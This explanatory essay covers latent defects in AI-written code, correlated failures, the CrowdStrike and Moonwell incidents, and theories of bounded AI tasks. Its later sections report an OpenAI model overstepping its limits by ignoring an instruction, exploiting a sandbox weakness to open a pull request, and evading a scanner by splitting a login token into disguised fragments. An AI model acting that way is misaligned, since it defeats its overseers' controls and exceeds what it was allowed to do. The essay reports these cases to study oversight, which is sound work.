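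Engineers spent part of that day finding the cause. At 19:00 Microsoft paused all deployments and configuration changes as a precaution, which is sensible when a recent change may be to blame, but this change was months old. By 19:20 engineers had worked out that load from failed servers was shifting onto the rest. They began rolling out a fix at 07:20 the next morning, more than fifteen hours after the first alert, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

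Microsoft has tools for undoing a bad change much faster than that. But Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary of the preliminary report, said "our normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change" because the bug was several months old (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Flighting is Microsoft's word for a kind of staged rollout.

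Rollbacks, feature flags and staged rollouts work less well as a change ages. After three months of updates, the previous version contains the fault too, so rolling back to it doesn't help. Going back to June's version would remove everything released since, including security fixes, and later code may depend on some of it. A feature flag helps only if the developers put one around the change and kept the old code behind it, and teams often delete both once a change seems settled. A staged rollout limits the damage only while the change is still being released. Microsoft's engineers therefore had to write a new update that returned the connection-handling code to its earlier state.

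Installing the update was slow as well. Users' devices kept trying to reconnect, opening up to 68% more connections than expected, and this waiting traffic crashed servers again as they came back. Researchers call this a metastable failure, an outage whose own effects sustain it after the original trigger has gone. Engineers took groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half a region at a time, restarted them and brought them back, starting with Asia Pacific, then Europe. The impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 the next day, after further monitoring and clearing the email backlog, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

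buckleyPLANET advises administrators to look back 90 days or more when they investigate a major incident, since a review of the last week or two would have missed the July change. Exactly 90 days would have missed it as well. Even four months is short compared with some dormant faults. In the same period iTnews reported on a bug that could crash the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, and that had been there for 11 years.

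One outage isn't enough to estimate how common such faults are. A wait of around four months is compatible with a 1/120 chance of triggering the fault each day, but also with much higher and much lower chances. Companies also write reports about latent defects that bring down email around the world, but rarely about those that are never triggered.

### How long issues stay in AI-written code

There is better evidence on how long faults remain in AI-written code after a commit than on when they first cause trouble. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 AI-authored commits in 6,299 public GitHub repositories and checked whether the issues those commits introduced were still in the code.

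The researchers identified AI-authored commits by explicit traces in the project's history: the account that made the commit, the author's name or email address, or a line naming an AI tool as co-author. They included only repositories with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity, and only changes to production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Claude and GitHub Copilot account for about 85% of the commits, and Cursor, Devin and Gemini for the rest. Two of the researchers checked 100 commits by hand and found the attribution right for 99; they couldn't check the other because its repository had become unavailable. The traces are therefore reliable where they exist, but many developers use AI without leaving one, and a commit with an AI label can still contain a person's edits.

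Liu and colleagues looked for issues using static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. They ran standard tools on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted an issue as introduced by the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such issues, introduced by 9.1% of the commits.

Most of these issues were minor. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, made up 89.3%. Typical examples are unused variables and error handlers that silently ignore every kind of error. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, mostly references to variables for which the tool found no definition. The remaining 4.7% were security issues, such as building a file path from unchecked input.

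Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest revision of its repository. Of the 464,900 they could track, 105,364 were still there, or 22.7%. They also broke the figures down by age:

| Time since the issue entered the code | Issues tracked | Still present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
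| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

The share of issues still present doesn't fall with age, as it would if developers removed them at a steady rate. Developers may fix many issues within days and then leave the rest alone. Some cases fit that explanation. For example, a maintainer of Stirling-PDF, a popular document tool, removed an unused variable the day after a Claude commit added it. But the four age groups contain different issues from different projects and months, and probably from different versions of the AI tools, so the table doesn't show how one set of issues changes over time. More than half of the tracked issues were less than three months old, so the overall 22.7% mostly reflects young ones.

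Liu and colleagues estimated the error in these measurements by inspecting another 99 issues by hand. About 86% of the flagged issues were real, and the label "still present" or "gone" was right 84.8% of the time. The error rates they give imply that 48 of the 99 issues were still present, more than twice the share in the full data, so the sample wasn't very representative. If the labels were wrong equally often across the full data, the true survival rate would be about 16% rather than 22.7%, though this correction is rough because it rests on only 99 cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that their measured rate is slightly too low, because they count an issue as resolved when somebody deletes or rewrites the whole file without meaning to fix anything.

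Even a perfectly measured survival rate would not give the share of AI-written faults waiting to cause harm, because it also counts issues like unused variables, which can stay in a program for ten years without affecting anybody. The correctness and security issues matter more here, and a few of them are latent defects of the kind in the model. In December 2024 a commit by Devin, a coding agent, added a web request with no time limit, and the request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked. It works while the remote service answers, but the program may hang if the service ever fails to respond. In another project, a Copilot commit added code that runs a system command in a way that becomes dangerous if text from an untrusted user later reaches it. The trigger could be a second change, made months later, that looks harmless to its reviewer.

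Other faults had simple triggers and still lasted for weeks. A Devin commit in Firecrawl, a widely used open-source project, passed a variable that didn't exist, so the function failed whenever that part of it ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days after the commit. For some of those weeks, nobody may have used the function, or people may have known about the error but had other work to do.

Static analysis is also likely to miss the faults that are hardest to trigger. The Microsoft defect depended on load and the number of processor cores, so a tool that matches patterns in source code would probably have missed it. The survival figures therefore cover many faults that are easy to see and few that need an unusual combination of circumstances.

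The study has no matched group of human-written commits, so it can't show whether AI introduces more issues than people do or whether its issues last longer. Liu and colleagues left out this comparison because unlabelled commits may also contain AI-written code, which would make the human group unreliable. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written software also lingered for a long time. The AI commits they studied removed slightly more code smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748, but introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. Someone choosing between an agent and an engineer would need a comparison with human-written commits, but the argument about delayed action depends only on the weaker finding that some faults stay in the code for months after an agent has finished.

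Liu and colleagues also checked only each project's latest revision. A faulty line removed from that revision may still be running in copies that people installed earlier.

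## What changes when one piece of code runs on many machines unattended

The reach of released code is the number of machines and people it can affect. The date function can affect every machine running a program that calls it. It can also affect employees who have never heard of the library but get paid on the dates it returns. Reach can grow after release without any change to the code, because another project can start using the library at any time. Download counts are a poor guide to reach, since one download may sit unused and another may end up in an app with a million users.

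When one piece of code runs on many machines, rare faults appear sooner and more often, machines that share a fault can fail together, and the code runs with permissions its author never had.

### More machines, more chances to fail

The fault in the earlier model occurs only when three conditions coincide, which has a 1/120 chance of happening on one machine on any given day. If 1,000 machines run the code under unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one fails on the first day is 1 − (119/120)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. A coincidence expected once every 2,700 years on one machine happens about once a day among a million machines.

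Wide use helps by exposing faults that a small trial would miss, and staged rollouts depend on this. But it works only if conditions differ between machines. If programs give the date library only the current date, its leap-day fault will not appear in 2026 or 2027, however many machines run it. On 29 February 2028, every program that uses the function to add a year to the current date will get a wrong answer.

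### Failures that happen together

Suppose a company sends an update to a million machines, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing because of it. On average, 100 machines will fail. How much the actual number differs from 100 depends on whether the machines fail for separate reasons.

If each failure comes from something particular to one machine, such as an unusual setting, the failures are independent. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is then √(*np*(1 − *p*)) for *n* machines, each with a chance *p* of failure. Here it is almost exactly 10, so the company will see between 80 and 120 failures about 95% of the time.

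Now suppose the update has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a fault that crashes every machine. The average is still 100 failures, but each update will crash either no machines or all one million. The standard deviation is about 10,000.

Most real faults are somewhere in between, because machines running the same code differ in hardware and use. If the failures of any two machines have a correlation *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always together, the standard deviation is

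√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 10 to 1,000, so shared faults can dominate the risk even when the machines are far from identical.

An insurer that covers each failed machine for $1,000 pays an average of $100,000 per update in both extreme cases. With independent faults, it can charge each owner ten cents per update plus a margin, hold $150,000 and almost never run short. With a shared fault, ten cents still covers the average, but one bad update costs $1 billion. At one update a week, the insurer would need about 190 years of premiums to pay for it. Signing up more customers doesn't help if they run the same code, because they all claim at once.

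Recovery is also harder when many machines share a fault. If a technician can repair 20 machines a day, 100 failures take five days of work, and the owners can meanwhile move work to machines that still run. A million failures take 50,000 days of work, and there are no healthy machines to move to. Engineers need to find only one cause when the fault is shared, but they still have to get the repair onto machines that may not be working well enough to receive it.

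### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 came close to the all-or-nothing case. CrowdStrike's security software includes a "sensor", a program that watches each customer's computer for signs of attack. The company updated sensors with full software releases and with small files of detection rules, which it could send out much faster. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of these files and to a fault already in the sensor.

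A new sensor version introduced the fault in February 2024. It added a type of rule for detecting attacks through the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for five months because the tests and the first rules all used a wildcard, which matches any value, for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it.

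On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st place. An automated check called the Content Validator had passed them, because it relied on the same wrong definition and expected 21 inputs, so it could not detect the mismatch. When a sensor next applied the rule, it read past the end of its list of 20 values and crashed Windows. More than 8.5 million machines went down, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). By 29 July, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update, a gap within the normal weekly variation.

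CrowdStrike fixed each of these faults. Its build tools now check that the number of inputs matches, the sensor checks that a value exists before reading it, and automated tests use a specific value for every input. The company also corrected the Validator. The most important change for limiting reach is that new rules now go out in stages, with a waiting period before each wider group of machines receives them. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July rules to one in a thousand of the machines that failed, it would have crashed about 8,500 of them and could have stopped the rollout there.

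Staging would have worked well here because the crash came almost immediately. It helped much less with Microsoft's email service in 2026, where the faulty change ran for months before it caused a problem.

Human engineers at CrowdStrike write the detection rules, and the company's analysis doesn't attribute any of the fault to AI. The outage is relevant to AI-written code because an ordinary mistake, miscounting a list by one, caused millions of crashes within hours of the distribution system sending it out.

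### Shared faults without shared code

CrowdStrike's customers' systems failed together because they had all received the same file. Programs can also fail together because separate authors made the same mistake, which may happen more often when the authors use the same AI model.

Engineers were studying this problem long before coding agents existed, because it affects one method of making software reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

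Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. The task was to write a program that uses radar points to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

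Most of these shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs from several tools. In each language, exactly 419 inputs made at least two programs fail. A fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests, so it isn't surprising that these programs passed. The mistake was avoidable, since none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

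Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two members of any group would usually outvote it. The remaining 47 programs averaged 173 failures. When two programs in a group make the same mistake, the majority answer is wrong.

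Human programmers also fail together, so some of this overlap must come from the task. Some inputs are hard for everybody, and an ambiguous specification misleads both people and models. Measuring what the model adds requires comparing programs from the same model with programs from different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Programs from different models failed together more often than chance predicts, and programs from the same model did so even more often, especially on extreme inputs such as the largest allowed value. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the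 twelve models were small or are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

Security flaws follow a similar pattern. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers gave three models identical requests for small automation tools, and only three of the vulnerabilities they found were unique to one model. For example, every script that watched a folder contained a flaw that could let someone reach files outside it. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) emphasizes the differences between models, each of which had its own typical weaknesses that recurred in unrelated kinds of application. Both findings can hold if models share some weaknesses and also have their own. An attacker who knew which model wrote a program would then have a good idea of where to look for flaws.

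These experiments show that one model, or several similar ones, can put the same faults into programs that share no code, but they don't show how common such faults are in real software. Wang and colleagues tried to find out by examining commits to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects between 2022 and 2025, and more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Their abstract reports that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, which would be the real-world evidence that the experiments lack.

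It is hard to tell which code AI wrote. Liu and colleagues relied on explicit traces in each project's history, while Wang and colleagues inferred authorship from the code itself, using five existing detectors designed for ordinary text. If the most precise detector gave at least 90% confidence that AI had written a file, they classified the file as AI-written. Otherwise, they used a weighted average of all five. They tested the method on about 40,000 files that people wrote between 2008 and 2010 and the same number that they had generated with 11 models. It classified 72% of the files correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

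The published error rates imply that the detector labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-generated. In the GitHub projects, it put the AI share at 25% for Java files and 27% for C, both below the 29% it should report if people had written every file. TypeScript had the highest share, 45%, but the human test sample contained no TypeScript, so the detector's error rate for that language is unknown. The study also puts AI's contribution at 60 to 68% throughout 2022, which is very hard to believe given that the share at Anthropic was still in the low single digits at the start of 2025. The detector may be flagging tidy, regular code regardless of who wrote it. That possibility also undermines the study's broader finding that AI code was already a substantial fraction of new code in these projects.

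The results on where AI code concentrates have the same problem, and they don't quite match the abstract, which lists tests among the places where AI code is common and describes core logic as mostly human:

| Type of file | Share labelled as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 38.6% |
| Core logic | 34.5% |
| Tests | 22.3% |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of vulnerabilities to people, but they label 51% of cases involving badly escaped output and 43% of those involving weak cryptography as AI-generated. If their detector's errors were random, the true differences between categories would be larger than the measured ones. But the errors probably aren't random. A detector that mistakes repetitive code for AI code will also flag the boilerplate that people write, where these two kinds of flaw are common.

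The results also don't show that the templates are near-identical, because they count vulnerabilities by category and don't compare the code itself. Two projects can both escape output badly without sharing a line of code. The experiments make it plausible that AI-made flaws recur across real projects, but this study doesn't establish it.

If the same fault, such as a wrong circle calculation, appears in many separately written programs, it will be harder to clean up than a fault in a shared date library. The library's maintainers can fix their function once, and each project's list of dependencies shows whether it needs the new version. No list shows which projects contain the wrong circle calculation, and each needs its own repair. But the programs aren't all released at the same moment, so they are unlikely to fail within the same hour unless a calendar date triggers the fault or somebody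 attacks them all.

### Permissions that come with the machine

The date function runs with the payroll program's permissions because operating systems generally grant permissions to a running program and the account that started it, not to individual lines of code. If the company later allows the payroll program to file tax returns, the date function can file them too, with no new version for anyone to review.

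Where code runs also determines how much damage a mistake can do. If an ordinary program reads past the end of a list, the worst immediate result is usually that the program crashes. Part of CrowdStrike's sensor ran inside the Windows kernel, where the same mistake stops the whole computer. The file of rules had no permissions of its own, but it controlled what this very privileged program did next. It therefore made little difference to customers that CrowdStrike describes the file as configuration data and not code.

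Operators can limit the permissions code inherits by running it in a separate process with fewer of them, as browsers do with web pages. CrowdStrike says it will move more of its functions out of the kernel as Windows makes that possible. But setting up a separate process for a four-line date function would take far more effort than the function saves, so in practice the function runs with all of its caller's permissions.

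### The Moonwell loss of February 2026

Moonwell's reach was tiny compared with CrowdStrike's, but its code directly controlled other people's money. Moonwell is a lending service that runs as programs on public blockchains. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral's value falls too far, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying part of it and taking some of the collateral in return. The code that sets the collateral's price therefore determines whether it can be taken, and bots watch for these opportunities and act within seconds.

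At 18:01 UTC on 15 February 2026, a change that Moonwell's token holders had voted for took effect, according to Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell*. The change switched several markets to a new way of reading prices, including the market for cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The code should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether to get cbETH's price in dollars. It left out the multiplication and reported a price of $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200.

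Bots began liquidating loans in the same block of transactions and eventually took 1,096 cbETH. This collateral was worth about $2.4 million at market prices, but the code valued it at about $1,200. Other users borrowed cbETH at the false price against very little collateral.

According to Moonwell's incident summary, as restated in The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*, contributors caught the error within four minutes and cut the limits on the market almost to zero. But correcting the price required a five-day process of voting and waiting. Such delays exist to give users time to examine a change before it takes effect. Nobody had found the fault during the delay before the original change, and the same rule then held up the repair while liquidations continued. The protocol was left with $1.78 million in loans that nobody was going to repay.

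The incident became known as a failure of AI-written code because the commit message named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, says that Claude co-authored the faulty code. Rekt's description of the commit supports a narrower claim, that Claude worked on the change and failed to flag the fault. It lists Claude's contributions as a fix to a number check, a way to avoid deploying the same component twice, the removal of an unused import and a test that prices are greater than zero. The list doesn't include the missing multiplication, so it doesn't establish Rekt's conclusion that "the AI made the error". The test that Claude added couldn't catch the fault, because the faulty price of $1.12 is greater than zero.

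GitHub's Copilot left four comments on the change, none about the price. Human reviewers then accepted it, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour. The voters were approving a routine upgrade to the price feeds, and presumably none knew that it would value cbETH at $1.12. Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer quoted by Rekt, argued that a test for plausible prices would have caught the mistake whether a person or an AI had made it.

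The auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism, saying a senior developer could have made the same error, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Moonwell's history supports his point, since it had already lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after mispricing a different asset.

Banks can often recall some mistaken payments, but Moonwell could not reverse the liquidations, because they were valid under its rules and the bots' owners already had the tokens. It could only offer compensation. According to MEXC's summary, Moonwell's recovery plan put the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. They would get around $310,000 immediately and the rest over twelve months from fees the protocol had yet to earn. The Cryptonomist (2026) noted that the plan needed another vote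 before anyone could carry it out. In late August, The Defiant reported that Moonwell had still not settled how to compensate people who had supplied cbETH, and that some who had never been liquidated still couldn't withdraw their money.

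## Whether software engineering is a bounded task

Moonwell's price change would count as a bounded task on a project plan. It had a goal, code to edit, tests to pass and a date to take effect, and it still led to heavy losses. It is natural to give coding agents a lot of freedom because their work is bounded in this sense, but whether that is a good reason depends on what the bounds apply to.

A task is bounded, strictly speaking, if somebody has limited its possible effects in advance. There are four ways to do this: by limiting what the agent can touch, how long it works, or what its result can do, or by making sure that somebody can check the result before anyone uses it. One limit can hold without the others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats duration, verifiability and reversibility as separate properties of a delegated task. For example, deleting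 a database can take a second and be impossible to undo, while open-ended research may take weeks and do no damage but be very hard to check.

### What a sandbox limits

A well-configured sandbox limits a coding agent's access and time. The sandboxes of agents like Codex restrict file and network access and set quotas for computing resources, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Code offers a range of permission modes, from asking the user before every tool call to working without approval. The limit on access is therefore partly a setting that the user can relax.

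Both limits have become harder to maintain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which call for a pull request on GitHub. It took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox that let it open one. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it for limited internal use after adding a monitor that follows whole sessions, not just single actions.

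Even a perfect sandbox cannot control code that has left it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish several things that people call "persistence" in an agent. A task, permission to act, or a change that the agent has made to the world can each persist. When the agent finishes the date repair, its task is over and its credential may have expired, but the code it wrote keeps running.

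Sometimes the result can be checked almost completely. The calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, so a test of code that adds months to a date can try every starting date in the cycle with every number of months from one to twelve. A computer can easily run these cases, about 1.75 million in all, as long as somebody has a correct rule to compare the results with. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", which *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises this way: whoever delegates a job keeps splitting it until a test, a proof or some other method can establish that each part is complete.

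Splitting a task works well for date arithmetic, but it would have helped less with Microsoft's email gateway, where the fault appeared only under certain loads. Nobody sets a limit in advance on what a public library can do, because its code inherits the permissions of whatever program calls it.

### Bounded goals

The idea that bounded tasks make powerful AI safer is older than coding agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, such as translation or engineering design, instead of one agent with goals of its own. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops, however much it knows about the world. Drexler describes ordinary development objectives as bounded in purpose, scope of action, resources and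 permissible side effects.

Drexler's safety argument starts from an objective that covers only a limited place and period and penalises resource use and unwanted effects. Improving a system for that objective, he argues, weakens its incentive to do anything else, because influencing distant or long-term events incurs a penalty and brings no reward. He extends this to development, arguing that designing an AI system for a bounded task, on given machines and in a reasonable time, is itself a bounded task because it requires no open-ended activity in the world.

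The agent's session on the date repair fits this description well, except for permissible side effects. Drexler's example is software for self-driving cars, whose developers know which cars it will drive and usually on which streets, whereas the date library's maintainers don't know where their code will be used. Drexler also distinguishes development from application, and says that deployment will typically affect the human world directly and often need a lot of human involvement. His claim that development is bounded therefore covers the agent's session but not the payroll run.

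Another part of Drexler's argument fits current agents badly. He expected optimisation to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, so that an efficient translation system could never plan a vehicle's path. But the Claude models that write code at Anthropic belong to the same family as the one that planned a rover's route on Mars. Drexler later judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted well, although language models had diverged from anything he had anticipated. A general model can do much more than its task requires, so the bounds have to come from the sandbox and the people around it.

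In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) contrasts an AI that carries out short-term goals set by its users with one that makes its own long-term plans. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's.) *Task-directed AGI*, from Arbital, a website where he explained such ideas, adds that the AI should be able to finish each order with limited effort, in a limited region of space and time, and that it could ask the user questions before and during the work.

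A goal with a maximum score and a deadline can still fail to meet the definition. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. If it maximises its expected score, it will never stop, because it can't be perfectly certain that the cauldron is full, and another bucket always raises the probability slightly. If it instead accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, it can fill the cauldron and stop.

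Coding agents usually work in the second way. An agent whose goal is to make the tests pass can finish, while one told to make the date function as certain to be correct as possible could keep writing tests forever. But Yudkowsky points out that the broomstick with the 0.95 threshold could still flood the workshop, or do any amount of damage after 1 p.m., because nothing in its goal forbids either. Similarly, the goal of the date repair was complete when the tests passed in March 2026 and included nothing about 29 February 2028.

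A bounded request can also produce a program with an unbounded job. "Retry until it works" takes one line to write, but the resulting program behaves much like the first broomstick, as the reconnecting devices did in the Microsoft outage. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the ideal as an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. A coding agent would have to apply the same limit to the programs it leaves behind.

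So released code can meet both Drexler's and Yudkowsky's conditions and still have very large effects. Bounded goals address their main worry, which was an AI that seeks ever more resources in pursuit of an open-ended goal, but offer little protection against an unintentional mistake in code that runs on millions of machines.

### Bounded answers and small decisions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies oracles, AIs that can act in the world only by answering questions. A coding agent that can only return text to a maintainer looks like an oracle, with the date repair as its answer to a question about a bug. The paper warns that even such a narrow system is difficult to control. One reason, according to Drexler, is that oracles affect the world through what their clients do, which can blur the line between an oracle and an agent. The line blurs more when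 the answer is code, because a client can run it without understanding it.

*Relevant limited AI*, another Arbital text, limits an answer's effects much further. It describes an oracle that can output only proofs of theorems in a formal logic. A simple program checks each proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, then discards the proof. People receive a single bit, so almost nothing the oracle writes can affect them. The text acknowledges that it isn't obvious such an oracle would be much use. This is clearly a problem for software, since a company that discards the code has nothing to install. The nearest practical equivalent is a script that somebody runs once for its result and then deletes.

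Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much and only average performance over a long period counts. If the AI starts to behave badly in such a situation, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano proposes solving this part of the problem first and leaves catastrophes for separate work.

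His formal version uses three quantities. The largest difference that any one output can make to the total value of what happens, assuming the AI behaves well afterwards, is *ρ*. The latency, *k*, is the number of decisions before developers can train the AI on the data from an earlier one. The total number of decisions is *T*. The aim is to keep the AI's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned AI, to the order of

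*ρk*√*T*

Dividing by *T* gives an average shortfall per decision of *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The guarantee is useful only if *ρk*, the total damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with what is at stake.

Shipping code can increase both *ρ* and *k*. It can increase *ρ* because a single output can matter a great deal, as CrowdStrike's file of rules did. The effect on *k*, the latency, is less obvious because *k* strictly measures only how long retraining takes. But developers can't train on a latent defect until somebody notices it, and until then the change counts as a success in the data. The time a defect lies dormant therefore adds to the effective latency.

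If *k* grows a hundredfold, *T* must grow 10,000-fold to keep the same average. Suppose an agent makes one change a day and, with feedback after one day, the guarantee reaches an acceptable average after 100 days. With feedback after 100 days, it would take a million days. Real agents may learn much faster than the guarantee requires. Christiano also allows for facts that nobody will learn for years, where he aims only for decisions that look best given what people can expect at the time. That is a fair standard for training, but it doesn't stop the fault from doing damage, and retraining an agent doesn't repair the code it has already shipped.

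Plenty of coding is still low-stakes in Christiano's sense. Changing the colour of a website's button can do little harm, and the site's owners can reverse it the same afternoon. But he warns that even in low-stakes settings, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each of which people fail to understand. A company that accepts thousands of harmless-looking changes could come to depend on a program that none of its engineers can explain.

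### Code compared with a live agent

The case for calling coding bounded is strongest when the alternative is an agent doing the same job live. A company could have an agent work out the payment date afresh every month, or have it write a program once and then run the program. If the live agent has a 99% chance of being right each month, independently of other months, its chance of going five years without a mistake is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. An ordinary date function that gives the right answer for an input today will give the same answer for that input in five years.

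People can also study a program for as long as they like before it runs. A live agent may take steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved. OpenAI describes a case involving the same long-running model, which had tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them as the program ran. A monitor has to catch such behavior as it happens, whereas a pull request doesn't change while a reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can ask for a simpler version.

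Zhu and Cai regard software engineering as unusually easy to inspect compared with other work that has real consequences. The agent works in isolation, version control records exactly which lines it changed, tests specify part of what the program should do, and the project can often undo a failed change. They suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests may be easier to verify than a more capable model that operates a user's account by clicking through it. If the maintainers of the date library publish a corrected version, the automatic updates that delivered the fault will also deliver the fix to many of its users.

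These advantages make it reasonable to give an agent more freedom to write payroll software than to run payroll, but they are less complete than they sound. The 55% figure assumes that the live agent may fail in any month, while the program repeats an answer that someone has already checked. A real program keeps receiving inputs that nobody has checked, such as the first 29 February after its release. If it handles that date wrongly, it will do so everywhere it runs at once, whereas live agents might have made scattered mistakes.

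Zhu and Cai themselves describe the checks as incomplete. Tests cover only part of the intended behaviour, and an agent that writes its own tests can build the same mistaken assumption into both the code and the tests. A plausible change can introduce a security flaw that the tests don't cover. If the agent may install third-party packages or use the network, attackers also have more ways in.

Replacing code also has limits, as OpenAI found after its model opened the pull request in the NanoGPT contest. The company closed the request quickly, but other entrants had already seen its new schedule for reducing the learning rate during training. Six successive record entries cited the method, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the request during a separate evaluation. The code was useful and did no apparent harm, and each entrant chose to use it. But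 the method spread even though nobody had merged the request, and closing it did not stop others from using the method. If the method had been attractive but subtly faulty, the fault would have remained in six other entries after the request was closed.

### Where the task ends

One way to keep coding bounded is to define the agent's task as ending with its proposal, since a person decides separately whether to release it. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) comes close to this in its criteria for using agents. In one example, it treats "bounded risk" as satisfied because a developer checks the output before posting it and the actions are reversible. This approach is simple and lets agents work quickly in a sandbox, but it makes the developer's check the only limit on what the result can do. On projects that merge and release automatically, nobody makes a separate decision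 about each change. Calling the actions "reversible" can also mislead, as the NanoGPT pull request showed.

Relying on a person at every release also takes a lot of human time. In a discussion below *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's proposal, arguing that an AI that needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He would have the AI predict what the human would say and consult them only occasionally. Yudkowsky replies that predicting people well enough may be much harder than carrying out limited orders conservatively. Software companies already face a version of this choice when they decide whether to let an automated reviewer approve routine changes.

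The opposite view is that software engineering is unbounded because release is its purpose. The date repair would be pointless if nobody ran it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) supports part of this view by arguing that software engineering extends beyond coding. It would reserve the title "software engineer" for an AI agent that takes on responsibilities across a system's whole life and is accountable for them. On that definition, an agent that only writes code in a sandbox isn't yet doing software engineering, because the whole job can't be done inside one.

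But calling all software engineering unbounded is too broad. Translated medicine leaflets and drawings of bridges are also made to be used by people the author will never meet. If all such work is unbounded, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to supervise. A manager who took it literally would have to check a script for renaming holiday photographs as closely as hospital dosing software, and would probably check the dosing software too little. A lot of code is also never released, because its author runs it once and deletes it.

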